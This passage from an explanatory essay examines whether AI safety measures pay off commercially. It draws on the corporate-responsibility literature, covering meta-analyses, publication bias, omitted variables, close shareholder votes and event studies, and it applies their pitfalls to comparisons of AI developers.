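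This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, most of which buy its models and don't compete with it. It answers Gomez less well, because a serious challenger would soon pass $500 million in revenue and lose the exemption, and because his complaint was mainly about who writes the standards.

Anthropic's record on legislation doesn't fit the charge well either. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, criticises the company for opposing SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill, and then endorsing the much weaker SB 53. A company that wanted to burden its rivals as heavily as possible might have preferred the stronger bill, though it would have burdened Anthropic too. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He says AI companies spent years stalling any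 meaningful regulation, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Kahn (2026) answers Sacks by noting that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear. The accusers also have their own interests, since Gomez sells models that compete with Claude and Sacks is a venture investor.

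If the charge is right in even a few cases, it changes how to interpret a finding that safety costs little. Suppose a developer lobbies for a safety rule, spends $20 million a year following it, and gains $100 million a year in profit from the customers of a smaller rival that leaves the market, for a net gain of $80 million a year. A study would show that the rule paid for itself, even though no customer wanted the extra safety and the public now has fewer products to choose from. To distinguish this from a real preference for safety, researchers would need to know whether customers were already moving to the careful developer before the rule took effect.

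### Why there may be no general answer

In 2000, the management scholars Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel criticised how other researchers measured the link between corporate responsibility and profit. A year later, in *Corporate Social Responsibility* (2001), they offered a reason to expect that responsibility neither raises nor lowers profit in general. Their theory treats corporate social responsibility as something that companies supply and other people demand. They define it as conduct that benefits society beyond what the law and the company's own interests require.

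The demand comes from customers who will pay more for a responsibly made product, and from employees, investors and others who care how the company behaves. To meet it, the company must spend money on staff, equipment and materials. McWilliams and Siegel argued that managers should treat this spending like any other investment and add more responsibility until the cost of one more unit (the marginal cost) equals the extra income from that unit (the marginal revenue).

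Suppose a developer can pay outside experts to test its model, at $10 million a round. The first round brings in $25 million from customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought, the second $15 million and the third $10 million. A fourth would bring in $4 million, so the developer stops after the third. It has spent $30 million and gained $50 million, so testing has raised its profit by $20 million.

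Its rivals will notice. Suppose there are ten similar developers, and each one that tests buys the same three rounds. Suppose also that customers will spend an extra $150 million a year in total for tested models, split equally among the developers that test.

| Developers that test | Extra revenue for each | Cost for each | Extra profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $30 million | $120 million |
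| 3 | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $30 million | $30 million | 0 |
| 6 | $25 million | $30 million | −$5 million |

The first developer to test does very well. Others copy it until five are testing, and a sixth would lose money by joining them. The market is then in equilibrium, meaning no developer can gain by changing what it does. The five that test have higher costs and higher revenue than the five that don't, and all ten earn the same profit.

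A researcher who compared the two groups would find no link between testing and profit. Developers spend $150 million on testing and customers pay them $150 million for it, so this result wouldn't mean that testing is free or that customers don't care about it. The result also depends on when the study is done, because the researcher would have found that testing pays if only three developers had adopted it, and that it loses money if six had.

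If a law required all ten developers to test and customers still paid only $150 million extra in total, each developer would gain $15 million in revenue and spend $30 million on testing. Each would be $15 million worse off, but none would fall behind the others, as with a filter that every developer adopts.

McWilliams and Siegel expected a company's level of social responsibility to depend on factors including its size, its spending on research and advertising, its sales to government, its customers' incomes, the labour market and the age of its industry. For AI, the type of customer may matter most. Dario Amodei told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to earn money from advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, while business customers want much the same things from a model as a safety-minded developer does. If he is right, the same safety measure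 could make money for a developer that sells to banks but lose money for one that runs a free chatbot.

### How well the theory fits AI developers

The theory applies only if companies can copy each other. Some safety measures, such as a better filter or a round of outside testing, are fairly easy to copy, but a reputation built over several years is not, so a developer with one may keep its advantage for a long time. New companies also can't easily enter the market. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that training a leading model would soon cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. With only a handful of leading developers, competition may not bring down an unusually high profit.

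Customers also have to be able to check the safety they are paying for. A bank can test whether a chatbot leaks account details, but it can't easily check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it has little reason to pay to find out. The theory predicts that companies will supply the safety their customers and staff will pay for, which may be far less than the public needs.

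Companies must also care enough about profit to drop measures that lose money. Anthropic's founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company goes public, so they could keep an unprofitable measure that other shareholders disliked. The company could also afford to do so for some time, since Mowshowitz calculates that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

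The theory is weakest on timing, because a market reaches equilibrium only after companies have seen what works, copied it and adjusted. Anthropic said in its 2025 statement that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. In a market changing that fast, managers cannot know how much revenue another round of testing will bring in. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. The next model may arrive before customers' preferences have had time to affect prices.

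In the theory, a company that spends too much on responsibility can also cut back and recover, whereas in the race argument its disadvantage may keep growing. Which account is more accurate may depend on the safety measure. A developer can loosen an overly strict filter within days but would need much longer to catch up after missing a generation of models.

McWilliams and Siegel's argument is therefore most useful for modest, easily copied measures in markets where customers can judge the result, and it is of little use for long pauses.

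The three views disagree about facts as well as theory, and evidence on four questions would help to decide between them:

- Does safety work make a model worse at the tasks customers pay for? If it does, a careful developer starts at a disadvantage even before it has released anything. If the same work makes the model more reliable, it may start ahead.
- What do refusals and safeguards cost once people are using the model? They may drive users away, slow the product down and raise running costs, or few people may notice them.
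- Do customers prefer a safer developer when performance and price are the same? The view that safety pays needs many of them to do so, while the supply-and-demand theory needs only some, and expects their extra spending to bring less profit as rivals copy the measure.
- How much does a developer lose when it delays a model, withholds one or falls out with a government, and does it recover? The race argument predicts that the loss will grow, and a quick recovery would count against it.

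## What studies of corporate responsibility and profit found

Since the early 1970s, economists and management scholars have argued over the same three views about pollution, charity and working conditions. The economist Milton Friedman thought that doing more than the law required would hurt a company's results. Others expected customers, employees and local communities to reward a company that treated them well, and McWilliams and Siegel expected no general link. The measures also resemble AI safety measures, because a factory that cleans its smoke spends its own money mostly to protect strangers, as a developer does when it blocks requests for help with weapons.

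A typical study gives each company a score for responsibility and compares it with the company's financial performance, such as profit as a share of assets. The result is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if the more responsible companies tend to do better. Results differ between studies, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses.

### The main estimates

The best-known meta-analysis is *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003). It pooled 388 correlations from 52 studies, with 33,878 observations in total, and found an average correlation of 0.18 between social and financial performance. It won a prize for research on responsible investing, and Sustainability Reports' *Moskowitz Prize Study Removes Doubt* summarized it as "corporate social responsibility does not cost, it pays".

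Later averages were smaller. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh found 0.13 in 2007. Rost and Ehrmann (2014), in *Reporting Biases in Empirical Management Research*, found 0.09 across 2,263 results from 162 studies, before any adjustment. Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic CSR*, found 0.07 across 344 studies from 1978 to 2016, covering 402,863 firm-years (one company observed for one year). The average fell to 0.03 when they used partial correlations, which hold constant other factors the original researchers had measured, such as company size.

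Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *CSR and firm profitability*, gathered 7,800 results from 512 studies. They used meta-regression, which relates the size of each result to how researchers obtained it, and also found a small positive link between corporate responsibility and profit.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 52 studies | 0.18 |
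| Margolis and colleagues | 192 results | 0.13 |
| Rost and Ehrmann | 162 studies | 0.09 |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | 344 studies | 0.07, or 0.03 with other factors held constant |

These estimates confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, because each team reused many of the studies it found in the earlier reviews.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. With a correlation of 0.1, differences in responsibility account for 1% of the variation in financial performance.

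The correlation can also be expressed as the share of the more responsible half of companies that are also in the more profitable half. With no correlation, that share would be 50%. The table shows how it rises with the correlation, assuming that the measures of responsibility and profit both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Share of the more responsible companies that are in the more profitable half |
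|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51% |
| 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 62% |

An investor who knew only a company's responsibility score would therefore do little better than chance at guessing whether its profits were above average. But a weak correlation can still correspond to a large difference in profit. Suppose the standard deviation of companies' return on assets, a measure of how widely they differ, is five percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, a company one standard deviation above average in responsibility would be expected to have a return on assets half a percentage point above average. On assets of $20 billion, that is $100 million a year.

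### Why the 2003 estimate was so large

Orlitzky and colleagues are often quoted for a figure much higher than 0.18. Their estimate after statistical corrections was 0.36, according to TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008), a business school's summary of the study. The main reason for such corrections is that responsibility and performance are both hard to measure. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) explain that random measurement error makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If researchers know each measure's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise, they can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both are 0.5, the correlation doubles, which would take 0.18 to 0.36.

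The correction is sound if the errors are random, but if they aren't, it also doubles any bias that inflated the original 0.18. Vishwanathan and colleagues didn't correct their main figure this way. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 for both measures would have raised it from 0.07 to only 0.09, still half of the earlier uncorrected estimate.

Part of the remaining gap comes from surveys in which managers rate their own companies. A manager who wants to look good may exaggerate both the company's responsibility and its success, which creates a correlation even if the two are unrelated. Vishwanathan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.13 in survey data, compared with 0.08 for records such as pollution reports and donations, and 0.05 for ratings by outsiders. Self-reports made up 35% of the data in the 2003 study and 9% in their own.

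The link has also weakened. Even without self-reports, Vishwanathan and colleagues found an average of 0.14 in studies published before 1998 and 0.03 in later ones. All 52 studies in the 2003 meta-analysis date from 1972 to 1997. Vishwanathan and colleagues suggest that responsibility set a company apart less once many others had adopted it, as the supply-and-demand theory would predict. But research methods improved over the same period, and better methods tend to produce smaller estimates.

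Rost and Ehrmann seem to have found the opposite trend. In their sample, 59% of studies published after 1995 reported a significantly positive link, compared with 43% of earlier ones. Both trends are possible if later studies were larger, because the share of significant results can then rise while the typical effect shrinks. For example, a correlation of 0.14 among 100 companies could easily be chance, while a correlation of 0.03 among 10,000 companies is statistically significant.

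### Differences between kinds of responsibility

Orlitzky and colleagues concluded that social responsibility paid more than environmental responsibility. Vishwanathan and colleagues, using a larger sample, found almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.08 for measures that benefit communities, 0.06 for customers, and 0.05 for both employees and the environment. With other factors held constant, all four were between 0.02 and 0.04. Dixon-Fowler, Slater and colleagues, in *Beyond "Does it Pay to be Green?"*, pooled studies of environmental performance alone and asked when it pays, since the average is a poor guide to any particular company.

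Researchers measure financial performance using either a company's accounts or its stock market value. Accounts record past profits, while share prices also reflect what investors expect. A policy that costs money now but is useful later might therefore reduce reported profits while raising the share price. Orlitzky and colleagues found that corporate responsibility was more strongly linked to accounting measures than to market measures. Vishwanathan and colleagues found almost no difference (0.07 for accounting and 0.06 for market measures), and the order reversed when they held other factors constant.

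The studies' settings and methods made more difference to the results. Hirsch and colleagues tested 42 characteristics of the studies and found that effects were stronger in industrial sectors, and stronger in China than in the United States. The effect also depended on the statistical technique and on whether researchers accounted for company size.

Many meta-analyses put doing good and avoiding harm on one scale, which makes the two harder to separate. Rost and Ehrmann included studies of how share prices moved after crimes, product recalls and similar incidents. They reversed the sign of these results, so that a company without a violation counted as responsible. A fall in share prices after a scandal therefore raises the average link between responsibility and performance. By the same scoring, an AI developer that lost $2 billion in an accident would count as evidence that safety is profitable,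 even if preventing the accident would have cost $3 billion.

Vishwanathan and colleagues come closer to separating the two by testing four routes from responsibility to financial performance:

| Route | Link from responsibility | Link to performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Support from employees, customers and others | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Lower risk | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.004 |
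| More innovation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

In the first row, a company one standard deviation higher in responsibility has a reputation 0.10 standard deviations better, and a company with a reputation one standard deviation better has financial performance 0.05 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two numbers gives the strength of the route. In the third row, both numbers are negative because more responsible companies have less risk and riskier companies perform worse, so the product of the two numbers is positive.

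The four products add up to 0.015, or 20% of the total link. The remaining 0.06 is a direct link that none of the four routes explains. The researchers suggest that studies have measured the routes incompletely or that other routes exist. Part of the link may also come from something other than responsibility.

Avoiding harm, which works mainly by lowering risk, contributes about as much as a better reputation does. The evidence for reputation is also weaker. When the researchers kept only studies that had followed companies over time, the effect of reputation was no longer statistically significant, while the other three effects still were. They thought this might be because there was less data, but it is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that an AI developer can earn much from a reputation for safety alone.

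The effect on profit also depends on a company's motives. Rost and Ehrmann describe three kinds of responsibility, taken from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. A company may make an ecological product because some customers will pay more for it. It may act on behalf of stakeholders willing to give up money for a cause. Or its managers may spend shareholders' money on their own causes, as when a company donates to an opera house that then gives the chief executive a seat on its board. The first kind should raise profits and the third should lower them, but a single responsibility score usually mixes all three.

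### Publication bias

A meta-analysis can pool only the results its authors can find. Publication bias arises when researchers write up, or journals accept, some results more readily than others. Medical researchers register many trials in advance, so reviewers can count the ones that were never published. Rost and Ehrmann cite a review which found that 73% of trials with positive results were published, compared with 41% of those with negative results.

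Nobody keeps a register of all studies of corporate responsibility, published and unpublished, so researchers look for indirect signs that some results are missing. Suppose the true correlation is 0.03 and only significantly positive results are published. A study of 100 companies needs a correlation of about 0.20 to count as significant, while a study of 10,000 needs only about 0.02. The published small studies will then report correlations of about 0.20 or more, and the large ones will report correlations close to 0.03.

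A funnel plot makes this pattern visible by charting each study's result against its precision. Without bias, small studies scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average, and large ones cluster near it, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. With bias, one of the lower corners is empty. The funnel asymmetry test expresses the same idea as an equation:

Reported correlation = a + b × standard error

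The standard error measures how imprecise a study's estimate is. If b is zero, small and large studies find the same effect on average. If b is positive, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests bias. The value of a estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find.

Rost and Ehrmann applied a simple version of this test to their own sample and to two earlier ones, using one result per study.

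| Sample | Average before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.124 |
| Margolis and colleagues | 0.133 | 0.037 |
| Rost and Ehrmann | 0.090 | 0.033 |

The first figure is higher than 0.18 because they averaged the studies differently. In six more complex models of their own sample, the adjusted effect was between −0.006 and 0.029 and was statistically significant in only two.

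They concluded that the main cause was probably researchers who never wrote up unwelcome results. The pattern of publication also looks suspicious, because 72% of studies in high-impact journals reported a significantly positive link, compared with 30% in low-impact ones. Studies that didn't control for timing or for differences between industries or companies had test statistics about three times as high as studies that did.

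Orlitzky (2011), in *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations*, reanalyzed the 33,878 observations from the 2003 study and found that the correlation between corporate responsibility and profit varied by the journal's field. The average corrected correlation was 0.22 in economics, finance and accounting journals, 0.41 in general management journals and 0.49 in business ethics journals. Researchers in these fields may have studied different things, but the correlation was highest in business ethics, where researchers are most inclined to expect a positive link.

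Hirsch and colleagues also found publication bias toward statistically significant results. This is milder than a bias toward positive results, because significant negative results can also be published.

Vishwanathan and colleagues disagree. Their funnel plots were symmetrical, and three other tests changed the average by only about 0.01. They also calculated that it would take 829,029 missing results averaging zero to make their average statistically insignificant. Rost and Ehrmann had already criticised this kind of calculation. With hundreds of thousands of observations, even a tiny correlation is significant, so the number can be enormous even if bias accounts for half of the estimate. The symmetrical plots are better evidence against bias. Rost and Ehrmann also accept that a funnel plot can be uneven for other reasons, for instance if small studies left out an important factor.

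The disagreement over bias matters less than it seems to, because the two estimates are close. Vishwanathan and colleagues, who see no bias, find 0.03 with other factors held constant, while Rost and Ehrmann, who see a lot, find 0.033 after their adjustment.

In a University of Zurich statement, Rost said the link was weak because responsibility improves profit and reputation but "also carries costs for the company". That fits the supply-and-demand theory, in which the costs and benefits cancel out.

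Publication bias could affect research on AI in the same way. Someone who proposes a new safety technique has a reason to report that it barely reduces a model's abilities, and less reason to publish if it severely reduces them.

### Little sign of a large general penalty

None of these averages is clearly negative, which suggests that responsibility does not usually put companies far behind their rivals. *ESG and financial performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015) reviewed more than 2,000 studies of companies' environmental, social and governance record and found that about 90% did not find a negative link with financial performance. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes studies that found no clear link, and a study can miss a real cost because it is too small. One of the authors also worked for an asset manager. But the averages support the same conclusion,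 even after the adjustments for publication bias bring them close to zero.

Some companies can lose heavily even when the average effect is near zero. Suppose nine companies each gain $10 million from a responsible measure and a tenth loses $90 million. The average effect is zero, but the tenth company was right to fear the measure. Vishwanathan and colleagues found wide variation, estimating that 95% of the true correlations in different settings lie between −0.14 and 0.27. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are negative.

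The studies also cover only measures that companies took, so they seldom include the most expensive ones. Vishwanathan and colleagues say their work reveals very little about responsible conduct that doesn't benefit the company. Studies of donations, safer workplaces and cleaner factories therefore provide some evidence about whether an AI developer can afford a filter or a round of outside testing, but almost no evidence about whether it could stop releasing models for a year. Few companies in any industry have voluntarily withheld their main product for that long.

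Companies that are already profitable have more money to spend on good works, so even a positive correlation may not mean that responsibility increases profit.

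## Why those studies struggled to show cause and effect

Between 1997 and 2016, the *Strategic Management Journal* published six influential studies of whether responsible companies earn more. All six used responsibility scores from the rating firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), but their results conflicted. Some researchers found that responsible companies were more profitable, some found no link, and others found a benefit only for companies that did little research, or only for the most and least responsible ones.

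In *Evidence on social and financial performance*, Berchicci and King (2020) combined the methods of the six studies into 3,200 statistical models and ran them all on the same 2,024 companies. About half of the models showed a significantly positive link, most of the others showed no clear link, and a few showed a negative one. Researchers could therefore get almost any answer depending on which model they chose, and could arrive at a misleading one deliberately or by accident.

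### Factors left out of the comparison

Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves published the first of the six studies in 1997. Controlling for each company's size and debt, they found that more responsible companies had a higher return on assets. McWilliams and Siegel (2000), in *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance*, objected that this comparison left out spending on research and development. Research improves a company's products, which should raise its profits and may also raise its responsibility score, because KLD's ratings cover products and customer relations. When McWilliams and Siegel added research spending and the industry's advertising to the comparison, the link between responsibility and performance disappeared.

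Research spending was an omitted variable in the earlier study. A simple formula gives the size of the error that such a variable causes:

Estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted factor on performance × association of the omitted factor with responsibility)

The association is how much more of the omitted factor a company has, on average, for each extra point of responsibility. If the omitted factor's effect and the association are both positive, the estimate is too high. If one is positive and the other negative, the estimate is too low. If either is zero, leaving the factor out does not bias the estimate.

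Suppose that each extra point on a ten-point safety score lowers an AI developer's annual revenue growth by 2 percentage points, and that every 100 extra senior researchers raise it by 10 points. Senior researchers also tend to care about safety, so a developer has 50 more of them, on average, for each extra point of safety. A study that didn't account for the number of senior researchers would estimate that each point of safety raises growth by 3 points (−2 + 10 × 0.5), when it actually lowers growth by 2.

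The table shows how two developers would produce this result if growth started from a base of 50%.

| | Safety score | Senior researchers | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 200 | 50 − 8 + 20 = 62% |
| Developer B | 6 | 300 | 50 − 12 + 30 = 68% |
| Developer B if it were only as safe as A | 4 | 300 | 50 − 8 + 30 = 72% |

The safer developer grows faster than its rival, but it would have grown even faster with less safety. A researcher can observe the first two rows but not the third.

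An omitted factor can also lead a study to overestimate how much safety measures slow a company's growth. Large, long-established companies may be more cautious because they have more to lose, and they may grow slowly because they are already large. A study that didn't account for size would wrongly attribute some of their slow growth to caution.

McWilliams and Siegel were right that an omitted factor can create a false link, but research spending may not have been that factor. When Berchicci and King added it to their own comparison, the link between responsibility and performance grew stronger. One possible reason is that companies in their sample that spent more on research had slightly higher responsibility scores (a correlation of 0.06) but a lower return on assets (−0.32). With one association positive and the other negative, leaving out research spending would make responsibility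 look less profitable than it was. The samples and the measures of responsibility also differed. McWilliams and Siegel recorded only whether a company was responsible enough to appear in a particular share index, while Berchicci and King used a continuous score. Berchicci and King concluded that the role of research spending was still unknown.

### Following the same company over time

Companies report their research spending, so researchers can include it in a comparison. They can't easily include the quality of a company's managers, its culture or its chief executive's values. But if these change slowly, researchers can remove their influence by comparing each company with itself in other years. In the example above, if Developer B raised its safety score from 6 to 7 and kept the same 300 researchers, its growth would fall from 68% to 66%. That difference of −2 points is the true effect.

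*Does Social Performance Really Lead to Financial Performance?* (Garcia-Castro, Ariño and Canela, 2007, a draft of an article published in 2010) applied this method to 658 American companies, using data from 1991 to 2005. It first compared companies with each other, as earlier studies had done, and then followed each company over time. The table shows how much performance changed with each extra point of responsibility, on a scale where companies scored between −8 and 12.

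| Measure of performance | Comparing companies | Following each company over time |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 1.509 | 0.618 (not significant) |
| Return on assets | 0.392 | 0.125 (borderline) |
| Market value relative to book value | 0.186 | −0.132 (borderline) |

All the estimates in the first column were clearly significant. The estimate for a fourth measure, a company's market value minus the capital invested in it, also went from significantly positive to slightly negative. Garcia-Castro and colleagues concluded that well-run companies tend to adopt responsible practices, and that good management explains their better results more than the practices do.

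Berchicci and King found the same pattern in their larger sample. Of the models that followed companies over time, 60 gave a significantly negative estimate and only eight gave a positive one, none of them significant. In their best-fitting model of return on assets, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's responsibility was associated with a return 0.27 percentage points lower the next year. For a company with $20 billion in assets, that is about $53 million less.

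These results are good evidence that fixed differences between companies explain much of the positive link in earlier studies, but weaker evidence that companies lose money by acting responsibly. A company's rating changes little from one year to the next, so errors make up a larger share of the change than of the rating itself. Random errors pull an estimate towards zero, which could explain why the effects shrank but not why some turned negative.

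Timing might explain the negative estimates. A company pays immediately for a cleaner factory or a safer product, but customers may take years to respond. Garcia-Castro and colleagues cite a study of ten British water companies in which better treatment of customers reduced current profits but raised shareholders' returns over the longer term. A study that compares one year with the next would include the cost but miss most of the benefit.

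Companies also have reasons for changing their practices when they do. Suppose an AI developer's chatbot causes a scandal by giving dangerous advice, the developer tightens its filters the same week, and sales fall over the next three months. Following the developer over time removes the influence of its culture and management, but not that of the scandal, so a study using this method would count sales lost to the scandal as an effect of the filters.

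### Profit that pays for responsibility

Waddock and Graves had also raised the possibility of reverse causation. They found that companies with good financial results later became more responsible, and suggested that success gave these companies spare resources to spend on employees, communities and the environment. They thought responsibility also improved performance, so each could strengthen the other.

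If every company gave 1% of its profit to good causes, one earning $10 billion would give $100 million and one earning $1 billion would give $10 million. Giving and profit would be perfectly correlated even if giving had no effect on profit. Comparing this year's giving with next year's profit wouldn't solve the problem, because most companies that are very profitable this year will also be very profitable next year.

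Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrument, something that changes a company's responsibility and affects its performance only through that change. If performance changes along with the instrument, responsibility must be the reason. Garcia-Castro and colleagues used as instruments a company's industry, several features of how it was governed, and whether it belonged to the S&P 500 index of large American companies, since well-known companies face more pressure to behave well. To remove the industry's direct effect on performance, they measured each company's results relative to its industry's average. They then found no significantly positive effect on any of the four measures of performance, and two of the estimates were negative.

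A company usually joins the S&P 500 after its market value has grown, so membership partly reflects past success. Membership is therefore not a valid instrument, because an instrument must affect performance only through responsibility. Two of the governance features also did not predict responsibility, so they added little. For these reasons, the results from following companies over time are more convincing.

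*A New Approach for Addressing Endogeneity Issues* (2020) used different instruments and reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 2,853 listed companies in China between 2008 and 2015, and measures responsibility by charitable donations. About 68% of the yearly observations included a donation. The researchers corrected for differences between donors and non-donors, then used the share of women on the board and whether a major earthquake had struck China that year as instruments. They found that giving raised return on assets. Further tests suggested that giving and profit each influenced the other.

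These instruments are open to doubt too. The researchers chose earthquakes because companies give more after a disaster, but in their model, giving was lower in earthquake years once other factors were held constant. Companies with more women on their boards may also differ in other ways that affect profit. Donations are also a narrow kind of responsibility, because a company can make them without changing its product. Many AI safety measures do change what customers get.

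### Ratings that disagree about the same company

All these comparisons depend on a reliable measure of responsibility. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. Credit rating agencies agree with each other much more closely.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied why six agencies' ESG ratings differ. It sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and separated three sources of disagreement.

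| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency checks whether a company has a code of conduct, while another counts incidents | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, while another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying and working conditions, but one gives working conditions more importance | 6% |

More than half of the disagreement therefore comes from agencies trying to judge the same thing and reaching different conclusions. The small share that comes from weighting fits a result from Berchicci and King, who combined KLD's data in the four ways earlier researchers had used. The four scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with each other, and all gave similar estimates. The choice of agency seems to matter much more than how a researcher combines one agency's scores.

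If the errors in these ratings were random, they would weaken a real link only modestly. With a reliability of 0.61, a true correlation of 0.10 between responsibility and profit would appear as about 0.08.

But some of the errors are systematic. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. An analyst who admires a successful company may rate its working conditions and environmental record more generously. A researcher who compared these ratings with profit would then find a link that the analyst had created.

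The ratings still contain some information, since Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that they are related to stock returns despite the noise. The researchers opposed forcing rating agencies to use one standard, because that would make an imperfect measure permanent and companies could learn to manipulate it.

Ratings of AI developers could easily have the same problems. A rater who counts published safety policies may rank developers very differently from one who counts incidents. Raters also know which developers are doing well, and may assume that a company with excellent models has excellent safety research.

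### Shareholder votes that narrowly passed or failed

Researchers could avoid most of these problems if companies adopted responsible policies at random. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) used a situation close to this, in which shareholders of American companies propose responsible policies and vote on them. A company where a proposal gets 51% of the vote probably has similar managers, culture and profits to one where it gets 49%, but only the first company passes it. If the companies' results then diverge, the policy is a likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

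Flammer estimated that adopting a proposal in such a close vote raised a company's value to shareholders by about 1.77%. The raw difference in returns on the day of the vote was about half as large. She adjusted it for the chance that a passed proposal would be carried out, because the votes are only advisory and managers sometimes ignore them. Companies where proposals narrowly passed also had better accounting results later, including faster sales growth.

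This is some of the best evidence that responsibility can cause better performance, but it applies only to proposals that divide shareholders almost evenly. Most proposals on social and environmental issues fail by a wide margin. Shareholders have a financial reason to reject expensive ones, so the proposals that get close to half the votes are probably cheaper or more useful than the rest.

Flammer's method also assumes that nobody can control which side of 50% a close vote falls on. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, found that managers win close votes on shareholder proposals more often than chance would allow. They warned researchers against using the method routinely. In an earlier draft, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), they counted about 175 proposals that narrowly failed for every 100 that narrowly passed. Managers can see the running count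 before the meeting, but the shareholders behind a proposal often can't, so managers know when to look for more votes.

If managers work hardest to defeat the proposals that would cost the most, the ones that narrowly pass will cost unusually little, and Flammer's estimate will be too high. But the draft covered corporate governance proposals, such as removing takeover defences, and found the imbalance only on topics that managers usually opposed and professional voting advisers largely supported. Social and environmental proposals may not follow the same pattern, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about Flammer's estimate but does not refute it.

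### Share prices after misconduct

An event study avoids comparing one company's long-term performance with another's. Researchers measure how far a company's share price moves around a piece of news, beyond what movements in the whole market would predict:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly it usually follows the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If the share falls by 1.5% instead, the abnormal return is −0.3%.

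*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) applied this method to 44,859 news items about misconduct at 2,309 American companies between 2007 and 2020. The table shows the average abnormal return over periods centred on the day of the news.

| News items | Over three days | Over seven days |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.08% | −0.12% |
| Less influential source | −0.004% | −0.03% |
| More influential source | −0.14% | −0.19% |
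| Less severe incident | −0.05% | −0.13% |
| More severe incident | −0.13% | −0.11% |
| More influential source and more severe incident | −0.18% | −0.22% |

The average company in the sample was worth about $75 billion, so the averages in the first row correspond to losses of $60 million and $90 million. The size of the loss varied with the source of the news over both periods. Muktadir-Al-Mukit concluded that it also varied with the severity of the problem, but the difference by severity had disappeared after seven days. Investors also reacted more strongly to problems likely to affect a company's finances, with a seven-day loss of 0.20%, compared with 0.07% for other problems.

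This method limits reverse causation, because a fall in a company's share price seldom causes news of its misconduct to appear that day. The company's managers and culture also change little within a week, so they can't explain the fall.

In *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2026) studied 3,720 events at 116 drug companies and found that share prices began to fall before the news came out. Investors may have heard about the problem early, in which case measuring only a short period around the publication date would miss part of the loss. Or the companies may already have been in trouble for other reasons. Neither the severity of the incident nor the influence of the source made a clear difference, so findings that these factors matter may not hold in every industry.

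A few very large losses can also raise the average. Akyildirim and colleagues cite a review of studies of environmental incidents, in which share prices immediately fell by about 2% on average, but the median fall was only 0.6%. According to Muktadir-Al-Mukit, Union Carbide's shares lost 31.5% after a gas leak at its plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. An AI developer might therefore lose little from most bad publicity but a great deal from one serious accident.

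Evidence that misconduct costs companies money doesn't show that they profit from behaving responsibly. Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites an earlier study by Philipp Krüger in which investors reacted very negatively to bad news about a company's conduct and slightly negatively to good news. They may have seen the good works as a waste of shareholders' money.

Event studies work best with thousands of events. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data, the standard deviation of three-day abnormal returns was 4.56 percentage points, 57 times the average loss of 0.08%. With that much random movement, a loss that small would need about 12,500 independent events to reach statistical significance. The leading AI developers have had far fewer incidents, and several had no publicly traded shares for most of their history.

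### The same mistakes in comparisons of AI developers

Studies of corporate responsibility could at least draw on hundreds or thousands of companies, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. The same mistakes would be harder to correct in studies of AI developers, because a researcher can't control for ten differences among six companies.

| Flaw | AI comparison that would repeat it | Likely error |
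|---|---|---|
| Omitting a factor that raises both safety and sales | Reading Anthropic's growth as proof that safety pays, although many customers chose Claude for its coding | Safety looks too profitable |
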